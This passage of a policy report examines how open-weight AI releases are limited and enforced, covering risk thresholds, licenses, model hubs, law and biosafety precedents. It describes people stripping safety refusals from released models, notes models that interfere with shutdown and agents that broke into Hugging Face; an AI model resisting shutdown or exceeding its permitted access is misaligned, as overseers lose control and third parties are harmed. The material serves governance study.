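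The developers in this example also chose a poor measure. If they had applied the five-point limit to the whole attack, the sixth release would have failed, because it raised the chance of success from 10.7 to 17.5 percent. But a series of smaller improvements could still pass that test. A fixed threshold, such as a ban on publishing any model with more than a 10 percent chance of completing the attack, would have stopped the fifth release, however small its improvement over the fourth.

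A new release can also help other developers build the next model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Thinking Machines was already training successors that could be more powerful. The existing models used as a baseline for assessing a new model may therefore have supplied some of its training data.

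Relative thresholds also spread the unilateralist's curse from one developer to the rest. If a single optimistic company publishes a model that is unusually good at hacking, every other company can match it without adding much risk. Under DeepSeek's rules, a model's level can therefore fall even though the model itself hasn't changed. Such a release by a rival could move DeepSeek's model from L2 to L1, where it would no longer need the committee's approval. An L3 model would likewise drop to L2 when OpenAI or Anthropic launched something stronger.

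DeepSeek has more protection against this than Thinking Machines does. Each model in the table would be the strongest open model when released, so it would reach at least L2 and need an analysis against the red lines. 程 reports that the policy also calls for evaluators to record both the marginal and cumulative contributions of a release. That is the right thing to record, but the published levels set no limit on the cumulative contribution, so the committee decides whether it ever stops a release.

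Comparison with other models makes least sense for loss of control. An attacker looking for help with a virus needs only one good model, so a second, equally capable one adds little risk. But if a new model tends to interfere with attempts to shut it down, every organization that starts using it creates another chance of an accident, even if another open model has the same fault. The release is harmless only to the extent that people switch from an equally faulty model. An evaluator would need to estimate how many new users the model will attract, which tests of its abilities don't measure.

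### Why not simply use a fixed threshold?

Relative thresholds have a reasonable defense. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, keeping another one private won't stop an attacker, but it may deny a hospital or university a model that suits it better. A strict fixed threshold would have the same effect whenever one developer ignored it. In the table, withholding the fifth model would keep the chance of a complete attack at 6.4 percent instead of 10.7 percent, but only until someone else published an equally good model.

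Justifying a fixed threshold also requires evidence that may not exist. To defend a limit of 10 percent, a developer would need to know how well its test predicts real attacks and how much harm a successful attack would do. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with a smaller testing budget is unlikely to be more certain about its own models.

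Comparing two models is easier, because if a test underestimates both by a similar amount, the difference between them may still be about right. But Zhang points out that comparisons of added risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Two developers can reach different conclusions about the same model if one compares it with what a person could find on the web and the other with the best downloadable model.

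The danger of a given ability also changes over time. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as organizations repair their systems and build better defenses. A threshold fixed years earlier could then be too strict. This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, and relying on it requires someone to check that organizations have made the repairs.

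These are good reasons not to withhold a model when withholding it would accomplish nothing, but they don't show that the total risk is acceptable. A developer can watch for a gradual rise in risk without knowing exactly where danger begins, perhaps by comparing each new model with both today's best open-weight model and the best one on a fixed date. Suppose the developers in the example required a more demanding review of any model more than 15 points above the starting point. The fourth release, at 76 percent, would trigger the review because it was 16 points above the start, although only four above the third.

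Choosing 15 points would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would not require anyone to convert test scores into deaths or dollars. The developer would not automatically have to withhold the model. It could ask outside experts whether society was ready for the accumulated increase, a question it never has to ask when it makes only a sequence of small comparisons. If the experts thought hospitals needed six months to repair their systems, the developer would have a specific reason to wait.

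### Do the two policies amount to precautionary limits?

A workable limit specifies a trigger, a default, a burden of proof and a condition for lifting it. DeepSeek's trigger is much clearer than anything Thinking Machines offers. Anyone with access to the same models and tests could check roughly where a new model ranks, though some closed models are hard to access. Anthropic, for example, first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. If DeepSeek counts such models as part of the frontier, L3 begins at a higher level of ability than if it counts only generally available ones. Thinking Machines has no comparable trigger, and acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step toward openness or what changes should halt progress.

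DeepSeek could, by default, keep a model's weights private and sell access to it. Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it describes a useful intermediate option. Customers can fine-tune a model on the company's computers, with their own data and training methods, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. This preserves much of the value of an open model for customers who want to customize it, but not for a hospital that can't send out its data. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, so it would have a commercial reason to prefer it to full release.

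Both companies accept responsibility for producing evidence, then judge it themselves. Thinking Machines involved more outsiders before release, but it published its detailed explanation 16 days after the weights, too late for an objection to affect the release. DeepSeek has also paid for independent testing, on terms that gave the tester unusual independence. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on payment that did not depend on the outcome. Still, no outside tester can block a release by either company.

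The conditions for lifting the limits are the weakest part. DeepSeek requires a safety margin but doesn't say how large, and its levels can fall because competitors have moved ahead. Thinking Machines says that new evidence or better defenses could allow it to open a model it had held back, but not how it would measure either. It calls its account a framework rather than a complete release standard, and plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping. Judged by these conditions, DeepSeek wrote a precautionary limit, though outsiders can't fully check it, and Thinking Machines carefully assessed one model without committing to a rule for the next.

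### From company rules to a shared standard

Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to limit the risks of publishing the weights, 观察者网 reports, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Özcan and colleagues propose that the whole industry tie a model's openness to demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. But similar policies are not a common standard if each company chooses its own tests, comparisons and acceptable level of risk.

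Developers could most easily share a list of reference models. One developer might now compare its model with GLM-5.3 and another with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the same model could be rated L1 by one and L2 by the other. A common list would name the exact versions, give their scores on each test and keep a fixed starting point. Whoever maintains the list could also track the total increase since that starting point. No single company has much reason to track this total, because most of it comes from competitors' models.

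Companies would also have to agree on whom they are trying to stop. Apertus's reviewers considered a moderately skilled person working at home, while OpenAI's study assumed someone able to retrain a large model. Both conclusions can be correct without being comparable. Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. A beginner with $5,000 and three months needs very different help from a trained team with $1 million and two years.

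Zhang recommends that developers specify these attributes before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. A company that found its model helps a trained team could not then claim that its concern had always been limited to beginners. DeepSeek's use of red lines from an outside framework is a first step toward another common element, since Moonshot or Alibaba could adopt the same ones. Concordia AI helped write that framework and also tested DeepSeek's model, so a standard that used the framework would benefit from testers who did not help write it.

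A standard also has to hold when one company changes its mind. If DeepSeek can remove its policy within a day without explanation, users can't rely on the policy, and rivals can't be sure that DeepSeek will match their restraint. An outside organization could hold the current text and every earlier version, and require members to give advance notice before weakening their commitments. Governments have so far done little to set the level of acceptable risk. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage risks, but Zhang finds that public authorities have mostly enforced transparency and left the technical choices to companies.

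Several developers would need to adopt a cumulative limit at about the same time. If DeepSeek alone stopped at 15 points above the level on the starting date, Z.ai or Moonshot could publish the next model, and DeepSeek would have lost users to achieve only a short delay. If all the companies with the strongest open-weight models counted from the same date, the release that crossed the limit would go to outside reviewers whoever built it, and no developer could avoid review by pointing to a competitor's slightly weaker model.

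## How can a limit be enforced on copies that anyone can change?

A shared standard for releases would achieve little if developers could ignore it with no consequences, or if anyone could republish an approved model without its safeguards. Only a few developers make powerful models, and they are easy to identify, but well over a thousand people alter and republish models, many under pseudonyms.

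### One model's path from release to misuse

Suppose a developer publishes a model on Hugging Face. Its license forbids using it for cyberattacks, and the developer has trained it to refuse to help with them. Within days, a hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the altered model under a new name. Another user compresses that model to run on a laptop and uploads the compressed version. A programmer builds it into a free chatbot, and someone uses the chatbot to help break into a hospital's network. The attacker may not know who made the original model or what its license forbids.

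| Step | Who can still act | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer, its funders and computing suppliers, regulators, the hub | – |
| The hobbyist uploads the altered model | The hub, or the developer through its license | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| The stranger uploads a compressed version | Each hub that hosts it | Copies on other hubs and private computers |
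| The programmer publishes the chatbot | GitHub, or whichever site hosts the program | The spread of the model behind the chatbot |
| The attacker breaks into the hospital | The hospital's security staff and the police | The harm already done |

People often alter open-weight models and republish them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. On GitHub, the researchers found 1,643 programs that used or recommended such models, and classified a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious. These figures are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody measured its error rate. They also omit private copies and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

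People posted about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when new software made the alteration much easier. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone tracking a hub may have to keep up with thousands of new models of all kinds every day. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

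### Who could sue?

Copyright would be a developer's best legal tool because it applies even to people who never agreed to a license. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, and a license can make that permission conditional. A developer could then sue the stranger in the example for breaking a condition, even if the stranger had never read it.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright can enforce license conditions on model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights' values. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it would probably deny protection because the weights are functional. A ban on hacking may also fail because, for a copyright claim, the broken condition must have some connection to the rights that copyright protects.

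Contract law is the alternative, but a contract binds only people who agree to it. The hobbyist may have clicked "I agree" before downloading, but the stranger may never have seen the terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. The developer would also have trouble showing that the breach had cost it money. The hospital suffered the loss but has no contract with the developer.

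Some developers weaken their own rules by releasing their models under a standard open-source license. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under the permissive Apache 2.0, the most common license for open-weight models. The models' pages don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache license with an acceptable-use policy attached. That would remove the contradiction, but not the doubt about whether anyone can own the weights.

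Restrictions also tend to disappear when programmers build models into other products. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5 percent of the links they traced from models to applications replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up on a different sample, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked separately at licenses written for AI models, which often forbid particular uses. Only 4.2 percent of the links from models with these licenses to applications preserved that type of license. Of 321 applications that used BigCode's StarCoder and stated a license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's restrictions.

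A missing label doesn't prove that anyone misused the model, and the follow-up covered only popular models whose developers declared their training data. But someone who builds on one of those 314 applications will see no sign that StarCoder's license forbids generating malware. Many of these omissions are probably honest mistakes, since programmers' usual license-checking tools don't track a model from Hugging Face to GitHub. A tool like the 2025 study's prototype checker, which could resolve 86.4 percent of the license conflicts in applications, would help people who want to comply.

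Developers have sent legal notices, but none appears to have publicly sued a user for breaking an open-weight license's rules on use. On March 21, 2023, less than three weeks after the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove material and act against the account that posted it. Shawn Presser, a programmer whose tool for downloading the leaked weights went offline, said he would contest Meta's claim, arguing that nobody can copyright weights. A notice can work even when the legal claim is doubtful, because a website has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one user's files.

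Meta later sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing refusals. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project took down its altered versions of Meta's Llama models, set up a backup of its software on a German site, and planned more backups. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says the full legal claims were not public. Both are brief secondhand accounts, but they suggest that a notice can get a known project to remove particular models without stopping the wider practice of removing refusals.

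The threat of losing a license matters more to businesses than to anonymous attackers, who have no reason to take it seriously. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis of Meta's terms, explains that Meta can end the license for any breach and require the user to delete all Llama materials. That would worry a bank that had built its customer service on Llama.

### What model cards leave out

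Careful users can learn from a model card what the developer tested, what the model does badly and which uses are off limits, but the card can't stop anyone from misusing the model. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these models, 99.6 percent had a card, 85 percent had an explicit license and about three-quarters included safety information, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable-use policy.

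These figures probably make the documentation look better than it is, because the survey measured safety coverage by searching for keywords. A card that warned only that a model "may generate harmful content" could count as covering safety, even if it didn't say what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand has not led developers to write fuller cards.

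Chae and colleagues are especially concerned about missing records of a model's ancestry. Many developers train on text that another model wrote, or copy another model's judgments about which answers are good, without recording this in a standard way. A hospital choosing a model then can't tell whether that model has inherited a fault from an earlier one. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists a model's ancestors, the influences on its safety training and its known failures under realistic misuse.

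Casper and colleagues found similar gaps in the technical reports for ten of the most widely downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of the effects of tampering with the weights, and none discussed ways to trace the model after release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but a review board can't check work they didn't describe.

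Even a complete model card describes only the version its developer tested. When the hobbyist removes the refusals, the original safety results no longer apply, yet the altered model may carry the same card or none. Cards would be more useful for enforcement if a hub required every uploader to name the parent model and describe the changes. The hub could then remove an upload because its uploader gave a false answer, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

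### What a model hub can do

Model hubs can act faster than courts and don't need to own a copyright. They can hide a model from search results, remove it or ban the account that posted it. They can also gate a model, which means making users identify themselves or request approval before downloading it. Gating gives the developer a record of who took the weights and makes users agree to the terms, but it stops working once one approved user reposts the model elsewhere, as happened with LLaMA.

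Removing a single account may do little to limit access to altered models. One Hugging Face account had published 936 compressed copies of such models, 11 percent of all those in the 10a Labs survey. Its profile and models were gone by the time the survey came out, but other people's copies of the same models remained available. 10a Labs doesn't report who removed the profile and models.

Republishing is concentrated in fewer accounts than alteration is, which gives hubs some leverage. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, so removing them would have eliminated about 4,200 copies and left almost 4,000. But only 364 of the more than 26,000 conversions posted by one of the three were of altered models, so banning it would mostly have removed ordinary models. Another account makes copies on request, and if it closed, its users could ask someone else.

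Hubs also need a way to recognize altered models that uploaders don't label. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find models that violate their policies. Fine-tuning or compression can remove watermarks, which are marks hidden in the weights. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping the ancestry of every model on a hub would take millions of comparisons.

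A hub could make the task manageable by checking new uploads against a short list of restricted models. With 1,000 uploads a day and ten models on the list, it would need 10,000 comparisons a day. Suppose five of the day's uploads are forbidden copies, and the test catches all five but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about ten permitted models along with the five forbidden ones, so someone would have to review each flagged model. The test could also miss a model made by blending several others or by training on a restricted model's answers.

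The hub would first need a rule on which altered models to take down. Removing a model's refusals isn't always malicious. Apertus's reviewers did it to test their own model, and investigators may need a model that will discuss an attack. 10a Labs classified three-quarters of the programs it found as ambiguous rather than explicitly malicious. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model and advertises its lack of restrictions. A ban on every model altered to remove refusals would affect many legitimate users.

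A narrower rule could target models retrained to restore knowledge the developer deliberately left out. Retraining can be cheap, so a hub probably can't prevent a skilled person from doing it, but the hub can make the resulting model harder for everyone else to find. The rule would have to cover more than one hub. 10a Labs found mentions of Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers that has its own model library, in 43 percent of the GitHub programs it examined. It found mentions of downloading directly from Hugging Face in only 14 percent.

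### Reputation, money and computing

When people break a norm, communities can also punish them by withdrawing things they need. Reputation matters most to developers who publish under their own names and want jobs, customers or research partners. It had some effect in 2019, when Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 after talking with other researchers.

Among people who alter models, reputation can instead reward removing restrictions. Projects built on one prolific producer's altered models had collected 4,264 GitHub stars, a mark of approval from users, according to 10a Labs. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs reward careful developers with safety badges and better placement in search results. These rewards might influence a startup looking for customers, but probably not someone whose audience wants an unrestricted model.

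Controlling access to computing power is a stronger way to enforce a limit, but suppliers lose most of their leverage once a developer has finished training. BLOOM and Apertus both depended on public supercomputers, whose operators could have required an outside review before release as a condition of use. Cloud companies could put a similar condition in contracts with startups that rent their chips. A developer with its own data center would be harder to influence.

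After release, cloud companies can still refuse to run a particular altered model. That would matter for a model with trillions of parameters, which few people can run at home, but much less for the altered models in the 10a Labs survey, 41 percent of which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and could run on a good laptop.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that agreed to cut off a developer might violate it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) reports that leading American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbor, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes that Congress grant it if the laboratories promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

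This trade would give the laboratories a reason to accept outside review, and it would address the fear that they would use safety as an excuse to suppress open models. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. The trade would also do little to restrain a company that didn't want the exemption, including any company outside the United States.

### Training without a single developer

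Controls on computing work best when one organization runs the machines. In a data center, thousands of chips exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Decentralized training avoids this requirement by having participants communicate much less often. Each participant starts with the same weights, trains on a share of the data for many steps, and then sends out a compressed summary of how its weights changed. The group averages these changes, updates the shared model and begins again. Participants can therefore work from different continents over the ordinary internet.

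The startup Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in November 2024. The largest decentralized pretraining run documented by March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion. According to its technical report, *Covenant-72B* (2026), the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and participants could join or leave without anyone's approval. They needed data-center hardware, and a blockchain system scored their work and paid them in cryptocurrency, so they were not volunteers in the usual sense.

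Decisions about Covenant-72B were much less decentralized than the computing used to train it. The organizers chose the design and training data, then published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license. The participants had no documented vote on the release. A government or model hub could therefore have found someone to hold to a rule. That would be harder if future organizers stayed anonymous or let software publish each new version automatically.

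Withholding a finished model would also be difficult, because in this kind of training every participant has a full copy of the weights. If 20 participants each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 64 percent. Any one participant could release the model against the others' wishes, so the unilateralist's curse would apply within a single project.

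Another design divides the model among the participants so that nobody has all of it. Several of them would have to cooperate to publish the weights, which could make release a collective decision. But the protection might be weak. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden portion grows.

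A decentralized project would also struggle to prove that it had kept a dangerous subject out of training, because any participant might train on forbidden documents. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which data went into a model without revealing the data, but Casper and colleagues report that producing them for a large training run currently takes too much computation.

### What the law adds

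Governments can punish people who never agreed to a community's rules. Existing laws against hacking and fraud apply whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none at all. Laws on AI models mostly cover developers and leave large gaps.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires their developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, but generally exempts models under a free and open-source license. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. A developer that restricts uses in its license might lose the exemption, because the license might no longer count as free and open source. The law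 could therefore discourage some smaller developers from forbidding dangerous uses.

The computing limit is easy to check but measures danger poorly. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about one-twentieth of the limit. A much smaller model that specialized in virology could be more dangerous and still fall below the limit. Regulators can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but they would first have to know about it.

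The law is also poorly suited to altered copies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. But the attacks on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't retrieve copies from other people's computers.

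China's draft export controls of October 2026 would cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The government could therefore delay or refuse a model's first release, but the rules would not apply to copies of models already released.

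This could make the Chinese government the most powerful single check on open weights, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest models. But it might not enforce a community's limit. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but officials could also hold back a harmless model for commercial or strategic reasons, or approve a dangerous one. Developers outside China would have no say.

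The United States relies mainly on promises. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. A committee of each company's board would review reports on those controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

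The commitment could still help a review board, because an independent audit would give the board evidence that now stays inside the company. But Duball mentions no special condition for publishing weights, and the signatories don't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or any community project. Trump opposes federal legislation that would make the promises legally binding. California's disclosure law, SB 53, applies mainly to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

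Lawsuits by victims may put more pressure on American developers. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. But OpenAI was running those agents itself. A hospital that sued the developer in the earlier example would have to trace the harm back through the attacker, the programmer, the stranger and the hobbyist, and a court might decide that their choices relieved the developer of responsibility.

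A US law that directly restricted publication could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the government might need to tailor any rules on open models to satisfy that amendment. A narrow rule based on a model's demonstrated ability to help with weapons would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing all large models.

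### Before and after release

A community has the most power before release, while the developer still depends on computing suppliers, funders and customers. They can require an independent review, and governments can make that review compulsory. After release, hubs and courts can make altered copies harder to find and deter businesses from using them. This can slow a casual user, but a determined attacker needs only one copy. Reviewers who would reject a model without its safeguards shouldn't approve it in the hope that hubs will remove altered copies.

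Hubs could also act before a model is published. Hugging Face and its competitors could agree, for example, to delay the first upload of any model above a stated computing or capability level until the developer had supplied a test report and an outside reviewer had read the report. A developer could avoid the check by posting the weights on its own website, but it would lose some of the hubs' audience, and its customers would know it had skipped the review.

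## How have biologists limited their own dangerous research?

Biologists have paused their own experiments, withheld details from papers, screened DNA orders and signed pledges about AI models. Funders or suppliers could enforce some of these limits by refusing scientists something they needed, while other limits relied on little more than a signed promise. The record since 1974 helps show which kinds of pressure could work on developers of open-weight models.

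### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

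In April 1974 Berg brought seven other scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the letter covered experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

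The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and as "universally observed" despite protests from many scientists. It was easier to observe because few laboratories could do the experiments yet, their leaders knew one another, and they had to wait only about seven months.

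The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, with roughly 150 scientists and a few lawyers. The organizers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* kept a few experiments off limits and set out how the rest could resume. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stricter containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

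In June 1976 the NIH made these recommendations enforceable by issuing guidelines based on them. NIH (2026) still lists the guidelines as a condition of its grants. An institution that does this research with NIH support must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents or violations within 30 days. The rules could set back even a leading laboratory. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a rival group to clone an insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

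The NIH relaxed the guidelines several times as the experiments proved safer than people had feared, but never abandoned them. In its *Request for Comment* (August 2026), the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape for low-risk work.

Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA have objected less to its safeguards than to who chose them and what the discussion left out. Most of the participants wanted to do the research themselves, and the organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the pause on some experiments, although they were making public policy.

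The organizers' defenders can reply that a few days were barely enough to agree on laboratory safety, and that a wider agenda might have produced nothing. But outsiders also proved able to judge safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

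The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents and set aside deliberate misuse. Scientists had a selfish reason to comply, since a biologist who handles bacteria carelessly may be the first to fall ill. Leaving out misuse matters more for AI, because the main worry about open weights is that strangers will deliberately misuse them.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The next dispute centered on deliberate misuse. In 2011, two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams hoped that knowing the mutations would help health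 officials recognize a dangerous strain in the wild.

The US government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to require this, but the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. The officials did not find one in time, partly because of export rules and freedom-of-information law.

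In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay. In March, the American board examined revised versions with clearer data on how dangerous the viruses were and reversed its position, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

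The researchers kept to their pause, but the attempt to withhold details of their work only delayed publication. The strongest legal pressure came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to obtain an export license before he sent the revised paper abroad. He objected but applied, and received the license in April.

The board's main problem was that it saw the research too late. The viruses already existed, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. A review board that first sees an AI model after training would be in a similar position, because the developer would already have spent the money and would want to publish.

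Partial publication also failed because nobody had a practical way to share the withheld material. In 2012, anyone who received the missing pages could have forwarded them. AI developers are better placed because they can let approved laboratories use a fuller version of a model without giving them a copy.

### From reviewing papers to withholding money

In March 2012, while the dispute continued, the US government began to review risky projects before and during the research instead of waiting until a paper was written. Its first policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause applied if researchers could reasonably expect the experiments to make influenza, SARS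 or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The White House also asked scientists with existing funding, including private funding, to stop such experiments voluntarily.

The pause at first affected 21 projects, some of which the NIH soon exempted. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing the most dangerous proposals before funding them. Only a handful of projects went through that procedure in its first years, and critics doubted that it caught every project it should.

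A stricter policy issued in May 2024 combined the earlier rules and covered more pathogens. Universities spent a year preparing to comply. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by executive order and told officials to write a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

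The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven include making the agent more contagious, helping it escape immunity or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A single independent body reviews cases that might fall under the ban, ideally within 90 days.

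Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals raise these concerns, and their institutions must certify the declarations. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. At that maximum rate, a scientist who made one false declaration a year for four years would have a 68 percent chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75^4). No organization has comparable power to check what AI developers report about their models.

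The policy shows how much harm a broad trigger for oversight can do. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but the new one asks people to judge the risk of research on any pathogen. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as warning that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all infectious-disease research.

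虎嗅网 reports that forty projects officials suspended in 2025 remained paused under the new policy. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged as potentially dangerous must wait until the agency has written its own requirements and the review body exists. A tuberculosis researcher could therefore lose more than a year of work before anyone decided whether the project was dangerous. A limit on AI models could cause similar delays if it took effect before its reviewers were ready.

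The ban does not cover most private research. Institutions that take federal money must look for dangerous work among their privately funded projects and report it, but the government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar rules. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a country or organization of concern to the United States. A university team could use federal money to train a model that designs viruses, and publish the weights, without breaking the policy. The policy would apply if the team asked for money to build one of those viruses and that work might meet the definition of dangerous research. The government has promised only that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

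### Companies that screen DNA orders

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. This helps vaccine researchers but could also help terrorists. Berman (2026) recounts in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that in 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox virus DNA to a private address.

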